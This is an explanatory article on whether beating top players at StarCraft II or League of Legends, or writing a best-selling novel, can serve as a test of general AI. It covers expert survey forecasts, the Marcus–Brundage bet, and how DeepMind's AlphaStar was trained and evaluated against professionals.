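# StarCraft, League of Legends and the best-selling novel as tests of general AI

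## What are these tests, and why are they taken as signs of general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, one that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it, so they have often used particular feats as markers. These feats seem to require general intelligence because people need so much of it to achieve them. Two examples are beating the best human players at a fast strategy video game and writing a best-selling novel. StarCraft II and League of Legends are among the best-known games of this kind, and the New York Times best-seller list is a common standard for the novel.

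Since 2016, researchers in a repeated survey have forecast when machines will manage some of these feats, including playing StarCraft and reaching the best-seller list. A well-known sceptic and a former OpenAI researcher have also bet on whether machines will manage a similar list of tasks by the end of 2027.

### The games and the best-seller list

StarCraft II, which the American company Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010, is a real-time strategy game, so players gather resources, build and fight at the same time instead of taking turns. In the standard competitive match, two players start in different corners of a map, each with a headquarters and a dozen workers. The workers collect minerals and gas, which players spend on buildings that produce soldiers, vehicles and aircraft. A player wins by destroying every enemy building, though most losers concede long before that. Much of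 the strategy lies in deciding how much to spend on extra workers, who take several minutes to bring in more resources than were spent on them, and how much on soldiers, who give protection now. Each player has to decide without seeing what the opponent has chosen.

Under a rule called fog of war, players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so the opponent's choices stay hidden. To learn what the opponent is building, a player has to send a unit to look, and the opponent will usually try to kill it.

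League of Legends, from Riot Games (2009), is a multiplayer online battle arena, or MOBA. Two teams of five play on one map, and each player controls one of more than 160 characters. The teams fight along three lanes and through the forest between them, and the first to destroy the main structure in the enemy's base wins. As in StarCraft, fog of war limits what players can see. A League player has far less to manage than a StarCraft player, who may command a hundred units. The difficulty lies more in coordination, since five people must agree within a second or two whether to fight, retreat or trade one part of the map for another. Valve's Dota 2 has the same format.

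Players and researchers compare speed in actions per minute, the number of commands issued each minute. StarCraft professionals sustain several hundred, while a program can issue thousands, so a program's result against human players means little without knowing what speed limit it worked under. The opponent also matters. StarCraft II comes with a built-in AI, a scripted opponent with graded difficulty levels, which is much easier to beat than a professional.

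The New York Times list works differently from a match. Each week the newspaper ranks books by the sales that booksellers report to it, with separate lists for fiction and non-fiction and for different formats. A book's place depends on what else sold that week, so no fixed number of copies guarantees a position. The ranking does not take the quality of the writing into account. Amazon also publishes rankings, but it updates them far more often and divides them into thousands of narrow categories, so a book can be a "best-seller" there with a tiny fraction of the sales needed for the newspaper's list.

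### How machines play and write

The first programs to reach a professional standard at these games learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. When the program wins, it receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the actions that led to the reward more likely. This takes an enormous number of games, far more than human opponents can play, and a beginner learns little from losing every game to a champion. Developers solve both problems with self-play, in which the program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so an opponent of roughly the right strength is always available.

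A language model instead learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, by training on a very large body of text. It produces new text by repeating this prediction. With further training it becomes an assistant that answers questions, writes code and drafts stories. Many current models take images as well as text.

Such a model can write a chapter on request, but to play a video game it needs a harness, which is the software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The design of the harness can matter as much as the model. It determines whether the model receives the raw picture on the screen or a list of every visible unit, whether the game runs at full speed or pauses while the model thinks, and whether the model chooses each click or only picks from a menu of ready-made manoeuvres that other code executes. A model writing a novel can get similar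 help, since a person or a program can supply the outline, keep track of the characters and throw out the bad chapters.

### The survey milestones

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as Grace recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report the rounds of 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and it covered 39 tasks. Each respondent saw four of them, which gave about 250 estimates for each task. Three of the tasks come closest to the two feats:

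- Top-level StarCraft: "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", with one condition on what the machine may look at, "given a video of the screen".
- An unfamiliar game: "Play a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones", to a modest standard, "about as well as a human novice", and with little practice, "after playing the game less than 10 minutes of game time". A further sentence allows that "The system may train on other games."
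- Best-selling fiction: "Write a novel or short story" that is "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list".

Small details of wording affect what these items test. The StarCraft item doesn't limit actions per minute, but it requires the machine to play from video, so the machine can't use the list of unit positions that a programmer could otherwise extract from the game. The fiction item accepts a short story, so it does not strictly test length. Grace and colleagues added seven new tasks in 2023, including replicating a machine-learning paper and wiring a house, and specified in each that the machine must work without further human input. The older best-seller item still has no such clause, so a respondent could reasonably have imagined that a human editor would help.

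Respondents had to judge when each task would become "feasible". Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get it working within a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. Separating ability from interest is sensible, because no company has an obvious commercial reason to spend a year on beating StarCraft champions from video. But while a public demonstration can prove that a forecast was too late, years without one cannot prove that a forecast was too early, since the laboratories may have had other things to do. The definition also sets no limit on cost, so a feat that takes a whole data centre for months would count.

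### What researchers forecast

The headline dates from these surveys come out of a calculation. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. For half of them Grace and colleagues fixed the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the number of years; for the other half they fixed the years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and asked for the probabilities. They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. If Fᵢ(t) is the fitted probability that respondent i gives to the task becoming feasible within t years, the group's forecast is the average

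F(t) = (1/n) · Σ Fᵢ(t),

and the "50% year" is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. As Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out, both the fitting and the averaging call for judgement. The form of the question matters a good deal too. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that outperform people at every task, respondents with fixed probabilities reached even odds at 17 years and respondents with fixed years at 34.

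A gamma distribution covers only positive numbers, so the fitted curve cannot put its halfway point before the survey. A task that machines have already mastered therefore still gets a date after the survey. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 on the list, including any they thought machines had already done.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) includes the raw answers to the StarCraft question from the 2016 round. Twelve people estimated when AI would have an even chance of passing the test. Their median answer was five years, or 2021, but the answers ranged from two years to sixty, and twelve people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

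The table shows the 2023 forecasts. In the chart of those forecasts, StarCraft comes just ahead of building a payment website, which respondents gave at least a 50% chance by 2028. The best-seller and the unfamiliar game are among the 33 tasks given at least a 50% chance within ten years. The table's remaining columns show how much the expected wait changed between the summer of 2022 and October 2023 among respondents who worked with fixed probabilities.

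| Milestone | Even odds, 2023 round | Change in expected wait since 2022 | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat top StarCraft II players from video | by 2028 | 0.5 years longer | 1.8 years longer to 0.9 shorter | 0.52 |
| Play a random new game at novice level | by 2033 | 2.4 years shorter | 1.5 years longer to 6.3 shorter | 0.21 |
| Write best-selling fiction | by 2033 | 6.1 years shorter | 2.4 to 9.7 years shorter | 0.004 |

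The best-seller forecast dropped the most of all 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and seems a likely reason, since researchers had just watched a program write fluent prose on request and had seen nothing comparable in StarCraft. The drop could still be due to chance, because Grace and colleagues ran the same test on every task, and the best-seller result misses the p-value of about 0.0016 that a strict correction for 32 tests would require. The StarCraft forecast stayed nearly the same number of years away from the survey date, so the predicted date moved about a year later with each year that passed.

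AI Impacts collected the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the survey gave even odds that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. A year earlier, the date was 2047. "Every task" includes StarCraft and novels, so a consistent respondent could not give either of them a later date than for all tasks. The analysis covers 1,580 researchers, and the response rate was 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

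In 2019 AlphaStar, which DeepMind built only to play StarCraft II, reached the game's grandmaster rank. On a generous reading, this met the milestone two years before the 2016 median forecast. But on a strict reading it fell short, because AlphaStar received data about units through a programming interface instead of watching a video of the screen, and because grandmaster rank includes many players below the very best. The respondents of 2022 and 2023 answered several years after AlphaStar reached that rank, but their forecast dates are still in the future. They may have taken the video condition seriously or not followed the game, or the gamma curve may have allowed only future dates.

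The ten-year window for the best-seller runs to 2033, so that forecast is not yet due. As of late 2026, AI-text detectors (classifiers that estimate how much of a text a language model wrote) flag some books on sale as largely machine-written. A book's sales do not show how much of the planning, selection and revision a person did, and the milestone does not specify how much of that work a person may do.

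### The case for the games

The short description of StarCraft II that Grace and colleagues attached to their question also serves as a list of reasons for choosing the game. They listed continuous play, a huge number of possible actions, enemies that a player can only partly observe, and long-term strategy, such as preparing a surprise attack and hiding it.

Hidden information requires a different kind of reasoning from chess, where both players see the whole board and, in principle, the best move follows from the position alone. In StarCraft, a scout might find an enemy base with few soldiers and a surprising amount of gas coming in. The enemy may be saving for something expensive that the scout did not see, or may have hidden an army elsewhere and be hoping the player draws the wrong conclusion. A good player weighs both possibilities, remembers the observation as it goes out of date,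 and decides whether to risk another unit to scout again.

A StarCraft player has too many possible actions to check one by one. A chess position offers a few dozen legal moves, but a StarCraft player with 20 units can select any of 2²⁰ groups, a little over a million, before choosing an order or a destination. The game also keeps running while the player thinks, so taking longer to make a better decision delays the player's response.

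Long plans make learning especially difficult. A building constructed in the second minute determines which units the player has in the tenth, and the simplest reward, victory or defeat, comes only at the end. From that single outcome, the learner must work out which of several thousand actions contributed to the result. League of Legends adds teamwork. Each of the five players must predict what the other four will do, because a move that works with their support can be fatal without it.

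Many decisions outside games, such as those made by businesses and military staffs, also involve partial information, time pressure and delayed results. People who treat success at these games as a sign of general intelligence are betting that a system that can handle all of these at once has acquired something it can use elsewhere. This is plausible, but knowing that a game has these features doesn't tell us what method a winning system will use.

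### The case for the novel

Long-form fiction, meaning a single story of roughly 50,000 words or more, has to stay consistent throughout. A character who cannot swim in chapter two must not swim across a river in chapter thirty unless they have learned to swim in between. Events also need causes, which must appear early enough to feel fair. Writing well at the level of the paragraph doesn't solve these problems, since every paragraph can be well written in a book that contradicts itself.

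A novelist also has to keep track of what readers know and suspect, and when each of those changes, because suspense depends on it. A detective novelist who wants readers to notice a clue but misunderstand it has to predict the misunderstanding. The novel also has to be original, which is difficult for a program that learns by predicting existing text. A story that takes the most expected path at every step will probably seem familiar to readers.

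Trial-and-error training also suits StarCraft better than novel writing, because the game provides much more feedback. A game engine automatically reports the winner of every match, and a developer can run millions of matches. A novel has no such automatic result, and human readers take days to read one and disagree about it afterwards. Developers often use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares texts in place of human readers, but this trains the writing model to produce what the judge prefers, which may differ from what people like.

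Sales are an appealing measure because buyers are outsiders spending their own money, but sales also depend on the author's fame, the publisher's budget, the cover and luck. The survey's phrase "good enough" excludes those factors and limits the test to the text. The main advantage of a best-seller list is that anyone can look up the answer, whereas under the survey's wording someone has to judge whether an obscure book would have been good enough with a famous name on it.

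The non-fiction writer Michael Lewis has proposed a similar test, according to Fortune (2026). He asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, why he did not have his company's AI write his biography from his messages and emails. Altman answered that "it'd be a really bad book" and guessed that a good one might be a couple of years off. Lewis suggested that, once AI could write a good one, he and ChatGPT should each write the biography from the same material and compare the results.

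### The Marcus–Brundage wager

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, has been writing lists of this kind for years. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) asked whether a machine could read novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive. By the end of 2024, Marcus's list also included writing books. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) sets out the terms of a ten-task bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel both men agree on.

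Four of the tasks are things one might expect of an ordinary adult:

1. follow a new film, with its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately;
2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
4. pick up the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.

Two call for professional skill:

5. write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases;
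6. produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.

The last four are at the limit of what the most able people can do:

7. "With little or no human involvement, write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction";
8. write screenplays of Oscar standard, again with little or no human involvement;
9. make scientific discoveries of Nobel standard on the same condition;
10. convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check.

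The book item is stricter than the survey's best-seller item in nearly every respect. Its standard is a prize that a jury awards for quality, whereas the survey's was a sales ranking. It requires books, both fiction and non-fiction, so a short story would not qualify. It also limits human help, which the survey item does not mention. The games item is looser than the survey's on time, since it allows hours, while the survey allowed ten minutes of play.

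To test for generality, Marcus and Brundage ruled out using ten completely separate systems. Some tailoring to a task may count, because people do not write fine screenplays without ever having seen a film. They suggest limiting this to about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. As in the survey, a task can count as done when it is technically possible, even if no company has done it. They left out robotics so that the result would not depend on hardware.

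Brundage needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks, so he could lose the Pulitzer and Nobel items and still win. AI would then have to complete the screenplays, the proofs and all six easier tasks. He could therefore win the bet even if no machine comes close to writing a prize-winning novel.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the loser's stake going to a charity of the winner's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even (20 divided by 22). Marcus and Brundage say that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and imply nothing about Marcus's. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, a group of only 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

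Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes out of ten would be strong evidence of generality, but they do not claim that general intelligence requires them. One reader objected under the announcement that hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-standard book or make a Nobel-standard discovery, so a machine that did so would be well beyond AGI in the ordinary sense. This is a good argument against making such tests a requirement, because if general intelligence is what people in general have, it cannot require passing a test that nearly everybody fails.

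### Chess as precedent

Even that direction is open to doubt when a test stands alone, as chess shows. For decades many researchers treated chess as a measure of machine thought, since strong players seemed to need foresight, judgement and imagination. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer IBM had built to play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ over six games. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second, following moves and replies several turns deep and scoring the results with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. That procedure did not carry over to other subjects, and the machine would have needed new programming even to play draughts. Chess programs on phones can now beat the world champion, but they are not considered generally intelligent.

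A method can succeed at one task and be useless for any other. People who excel at chess usually have abilities that help them in other fields, because they use the same brain for everything. Inferring wider ability from a single feat relies on this correlation in people. An engineer who builds a machine for one feat doesn't need to reproduce the wider ability.

Defenders of StarCraft as a test point out that Deep Blue's method needed a fully visible board and a manageable number of moves, and StarCraft has neither. That is a good part of why researchers moved on to it, but it shows only that the chess method fails there. AlphaStar was trained with reinforcement learning and self-play, a more flexible method than Deep Blue's, and the finished system still played only one game. The novel seems better protected from narrow methods, because nobody has found one that writes long fiction, and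 the systems that write it best are the same language models that write code and answer medical questions. It is less protected from human help, because an editor can quietly supply the coherence that the test is supposed to measure.

Grace and colleagues tried to word some tasks so that a narrow system could not pass them. Their Go milestone requires a machine to beat the best players after training on no more games than such a player has played. They note that DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, 2,000 times the roughly 50,000 that the champion Lee Sedol had played in his life. An ordinary person can pass the unfamiliar-game milestone, but a developer cannot prepare a special program for it because the game is picked at random. Its weakness is that it allows training on other games, so a system that has practised on thousands of titles may find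 little that is new in the one it is given.

A specialised system is one that its developers trained for one game or one kind of task, such as AlphaStar or Deep Blue. A general model is a large language model, with or without vision, that its developers built for many tasks and did not train for the game or book in question. When a specialised system wins at StarCraft, we learn that machine learning can master the game given enough data and engineering, but when a general model wins, we learn something about how far its existing abilities extend. This made it interesting when Elon Musk proposed in 2025 that Grok 5, a general model from his company xAI, play League of Legends against a top professional team.

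It can be hard to tell general systems from specialised ones. A general model that a company trains further on one game counts as specialised for that game, whatever it is called. If a general model writes a script that plays StarCraft, the model has shown skill at programming, but the fast reactions come from the script. If a harness supplies ready-made manoeuvres, much of the strategy may come from the person who wrote them. A score alone doesn't show these differences, so reports also need to state what the system saw, how fast it could act, what its developers trained it on and how much people helped.

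## How did a specialised system reach grandmaster level at StarCraft II?

AlphaStar grew out of a project that DeepMind, Google's AI company, announced with Blizzard in 2016. A year later they released software that lets programs play StarCraft II. Most StarCraft programs of the time followed handwritten rules. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that none had beaten a professional or even a strong amateur, although the best could issue tens of thousands of actions a minute or watch the entire map at once.

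A StarCraft II player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with different units and strategies. Professionals usually specialise in one. A preliminary AlphaStar that could play only Protoss beat two professionals in December 2018. The later version that Vinyals and colleagues describe played all three races, with a separate network for each. In 2019 it reached grandmaster, the top league, which is limited to 200 players per region.

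### What AlphaStar saw and did

At each step AlphaStar received an overview map and a list of all units not hidden by fog of war, with properties such as type, position and damage. The 2019 version also had a virtual camera, a window about the size of a player's screen that it had to move around the map. For visible enemy units outside this window, it received only the owner, type and position.

It then had to choose one of several hundred types of action, such as moving or building, and decide which units should do it, where to aim, and when to look at the game again. Vinyals and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at about 10²⁶ for each step. The types of action and the 65,536 points on the targeting grid give only about 10⁷ combinations. The total is so much larger mainly because the system can select any group of units.

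No network could score 10²⁶ options separately, so AlphaStar's network built each command one part at a time. It gave a probability to each option for the next part, picked one, and used that choice to calculate the probabilities for the part after it. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole command is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the parts already chosen. The network therefore needed a few hundred scores to choose a type of action and about one score per unit to choose which units would carry it out.

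The network had 139 million adjustable numbers. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, related the units on the list to one another. A memory component carried information forward, so a building seen in the third minute could still affect a decision in the sixth. A pointer network could pick units from a list whose length kept changing. Vinyals and colleagues added such components one at a time to an agent that had only imitated human players, and measured how often it beat the game's "elite" built-in AI. The basic network never won. Letting the agent choose when to act next raised its win rate to 7%. Adding the pointer network raised it to 36%, the transformer to 71%, and a method of placing unit information on the map to 87%.

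AlphaStar also set how long it would wait before observing the game again, and it could not react to anything unexpected until then. This wait averaged 370 milliseconds but sometimes lasted several seconds. Processing and the network connection added about 110 milliseconds to its reaction time.

### Learning from human games

Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network to imitate human players by predicting their next actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They also gave it a summary of each player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units, so that it learned many distinct openings instead of a blend. Then they trained it further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. The resulting agents, which had learned only from recorded human games, ranked above 84% of human players on average.

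Human games stayed important after that, because trial and error is a poor way to discover new strategies in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them, so training will push it back towards ground units. Building an air force and using it well takes thousands of suitable actions in a row, which an agent will almost never produce by chance. Vinyals and colleagues therefore started every agent from the imitation network, penalised it for drifting too far from human habits, and in some games gave it extra reward for following the opening of a randomly chosen human game.

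A smaller experiment, with one race and one map, measured the effect of human data using Elo ratings, in which a larger gap between two players means a more one-sided series. With all three uses of human data, the agent reached 1,540. Without any, it reached 149, below the game's "very easy" built-in AI at 418. StarCraft differs greatly from chess and Go in this respect, since DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered both without any human games. AlphaStar learned its basic repertoire from people, though it also developed its own style of play.

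### Learning from wins and losses

In the reinforcement-learning stage, an agent received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no other reward for the game itself. Because games last for thousands of actions, AlphaStar also learned a value function, which estimated the likely result at every moment. If the estimate rose from −0.2 to +0.3 over a few seconds, the actions taken in that time could receive credit for the improvement before the game ended.

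During training only, the value function also received the opponent's view of the game, including units hidden from the agent. The part of the network that chose actions never received this hidden information. The extra information made the value function's estimates more reliable. In one test, agents trained with it won 82% of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for agents trained without it.

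### Why plain self-play can run in circles

In some games, an agent that learns by self-play can keep beating its latest copy without getting any better. For example, if a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, a new version that trains against it will switch to paper, the version after that to scissors, and the next one back to rock.

One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the program trains against a mixture of all its earlier versions. When rock, paper and scissors are equally common in the mixture, no choice wins more often than it loses, so switching gains nothing. But this works only if all three are present. If scissors takes much more practice to play well, as some StarCraft strategies do, the mixture may contain only rock and paper. Paper beats rock and draws with itself, so the program settles on paper and never loses in training, although any opponent who can play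 scissors would beat it.

An exploiter fills this gap. It is a second program rewarded only for beating the current main program, so its results against other opponents don't matter. If the main program always plays paper, the exploiter learns to play scissors. A frozen copy of the exploiter then joins the mixture permanently, and the main program has to learn to beat it.

Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the main program's play, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. On average, an exploiter gains r − s per game by always playing paper, p − r by always playing scissors and s − p by always playing rock. These three numbers add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when r = p = s = 1/3. The exploiter can therefore win on average until the main program plays all three moves equally often. This balance is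 a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit.

StarCraft contains similar loops. Among the Protoss agents from AlphaStar's training, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cases in which A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, with at least one exploiter in the loop. Only about 200 loops involved main agents alone. In their smaller experiment, plain self-play produced an agent with an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also trained against past versions. But the self-play agent had forgotten how to beat some opponents that it used to beat. Its worst win rate against its own earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

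### The league

Vinyals and colleagues called their population of agents a league. Twelve agents learned at the same time, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. The main agents would eventually play against people. Main exploiters searched for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters searched for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Frozen copies of the agents joined the league during training, until it had almost 900 members.

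| Type | Whom it trains against | When a frozen copy joins the league | When it restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Self-play in 35% of games; all past members in 50%; in 15%, past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some practice against older versions when it wins too rarely | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
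| League exploiter | All past members | After beating every member in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with a 25% chance |

The restarts encourage variety, since an exploiter that starts again may find a different weakness instead of refining the last one.

The training system chose opponents based on win rates, because playing all past members equally often would waste many games on opponents that an agent already beats every time. It chose opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is A's win rate against B and p is a positive number. A larger p favours difficult opponents more strongly. If p = 2 and A beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A meets the first in about 1% of games, the second in 28% and the third in 71%. For struggling agents, the system used x(1 − x) instead,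 which favours opponents of roughly equal strength. In the same example, the shares become 18%, 50% and 32%.

In the smaller experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Training the full league took a great deal of computing power. Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's specialised AI processors for 44 days and played 16,000 games at a time. Together they used 384 processors, or nearly 17,000 processor-days. Once trained, an agent could play on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

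### The professionals' matches

AlphaStar's first matches against professionals came before this version of the league. On 12 December 2018 the preliminary AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, by five games to none. A week later, after more training, it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019. Its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), described MaNa as one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players.

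Several conditions favoured AlphaStar. Both sides played Protoss in every game, although TLO normally plays Zerg, and every game was on the one map that AlphaStar had trained on. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for AI Impacts, also points out that the two men faced 11 different agents. They played 11 games, including one in January, so they met a new agent each time and could not learn its habits in one game and use them in the next.

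On the day of the announcement, MaNa played another game, live, against a version that had to move a camera and had trained for only seven days. He won by harassing it in a way that exposed how badly it managed its units. Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were the most likely reasons for the agent's loss. The new agent was worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and agents with about as little training had lost 94% of their practice games against the ones that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa couldn't rule out that the December agents had the same weakness and MaNa needed more than five games to find it.

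### The dispute over speed and the camera

The December agents could not see through fog of war, but they could read the properties of every visible unit on the map without moving a camera, so they never had to choose between watching a battle and watching their own base. DeepMind said this made little difference, because a version that had to use a camera almost matched them in internal ratings. It also reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. Five days later DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high partly because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

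Korzekwa looked at what the fast actions were for. In the second game against AlphaStar, MaNa, the human player, had a higher average number of actions per minute and a higher peak, reaching 615 over five seconds compared with AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, when every action was precise and useful.

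Korzekwa then compared combat speeds, using another 15 games between professionals. Human players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat. Excluding wasted and economic commands, he could not confidently identify anyone who exceeded 400 to 450. AlphaStar had at least one combat burst of nearly 500 or more in each of its wins over MaNa. Korzekwa himself judged which actions belonged to combat, and he admitted he was no expert at the game, but the gap is large. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to establish than many critics assumed.

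Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, gives an example of such precision. Stalkers, a type of Protoss soldier, can teleport a short distance. AlphaStar attacked with a large group of them and teleported the damaged ones from the front to the back just before they would have died. Human players know this manoeuvre but cannot time it as well across a whole army. A player who can do this loses fewer soldiers in every fight, and so can win with a plan that would fail at human speed. This weakens DeepMind's claim that better decisions explained the December results, although only a rematch without the bursts could show how much they mattered.

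### What DeepMind changed

For its next test, DeepMind required AlphaStar to use the camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. DeepMind's October post *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that one AlphaStar action combines selecting units, choosing a command and choosing a target, which the game may count as three actions. The cap could therefore appear as up to 792 actions a minute on the game's counter. Camera movements also counted towards the cap, although the game doesn't count them. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* that limits over longer periods kept the average reasonable.

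Under these rules, AlphaStar was slightly faster than its human opponents on average, but its peak speeds were well below theirs. Depending on the race, it averaged 183 to 211 effective actions a minute, compared with 165 to 205 for the humans. The cutoff for the fastest 0.1% of moments was 487 to 655 effective actions a minute for AlphaStar and 671 to 1,259 for the humans.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different caps on actions. An agent with half the normal allowance was rated 1,536, almost the same as the 1,540 with the full allowance, while an agent with no cap fell to 1,392. They suggest that agents without a cap spend their training perfecting small battles instead of learning varied strategies. The agents played only machine opponents in this test, but the results make it unlikely that the new agents depended on using their full allowance.

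### The anonymous ladder games

In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder, the online system that matches players of similar skill. Players could opt in but would not know when they were facing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues tested each of the three races in 30 games after imitation alone, 60 after 27 days in the league, and 30 after 44 days, for a total of 360 games.

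The disguise failed at the second stage, after 50 games. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019) reports that players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Recordings also showed actions that would be very difficult for a person. DeepMind ended the stage while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, and used several accounts for the final stage. The table shows the final agents' results. The ratings are on Blizzard's matchmaking scale, which resembles Elo, and the percentages refer to the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

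| Race | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

All three ratings are in the grandmaster range. For comparison, TLO's average rating over 200 recent matches was 6,336. Under Blizzard's formula, a player's chance of beating an opponent rated d points lower is approximately Φ(d/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A player with TLO's rating should therefore beat the Protoss agent in about 54% of games and the Zerg agent in about 81%. So the slower AlphaStar, restricted to a camera view, was probably a little weaker than TLO, a professional whom its predecessor had beaten 5–0, though the margin of error is wide because the agent for each race played only 30 games.

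Anonymous games also hide a weakness that repeated matches would reveal, because opponents who don't recognise AlphaStar cannot prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues say that their test did not measure how easily people could exploit it with practice. In games where players believed they had met AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw it sometimes wall itself into its own base, crowd its army into a dangerous passage, or keep following a plan that had clearly failed.

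Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, examined DeepMind's published recordings and found that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively. Grandmasters beat it easily with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds gun towers next to the enemy base in the first few minutes. A timely scout would find the towers before they were finished. Researchers had valued StarCraft as a test partly because players must look for hidden information and reason about it, yet AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players while doing this badly. Korzekwa had already noted two possible explanations for AlphaStar's success. Either the system had learned planning and strategic reasoning, or the game requires less of them than it seems to. For scouting, the recordings support the second explanation.

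### Was the final version a fair opponent?

TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits and co-authored the paper, thought the final version felt very fair and that a person could in theory match its control. MaNa agreed that the new limits made for compelling games, but he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

Madan was less satisfied, because AlphaStar never had to recognise anything on a screen or control a mouse, and it could select units even when only a few of their pixels showed at the edge of the view. It also wasted far fewer actions than people do, so an equal number of actions does not mean equal speed. The interface gave it information that a human player has to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences and say there is no accepted definition of a fair real-time match between people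 and machines.

Madan proposed helping the humans instead of restricting the machine further. Players of old video games already use tools that slow a game down and let them time every button press to a single frame. If StarCraft professionals had similar help, a match would depend more on strategy and much less on reflexes. But this help would also remove the time pressure that makes StarCraft different from chess, so a win would demonstrate a narrower range of skills.

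### How close this came to the survey milestone

No version of AlphaStar played from video of the screen, which the survey requires. When DeepMind and Blizzard released their software, *StarCraft II* (2017) described a plan for later releases to provide colour pixels. Korzekwa, who counted the milestone as unresolved in 2019, had the impression from people who knew more about machine learning that adding screen input was within reach. That is plausible, but reading the screen from moment to moment is part of what makes the game hard for people, and the AlphaStar results don't show how well the same agent would have played from video.

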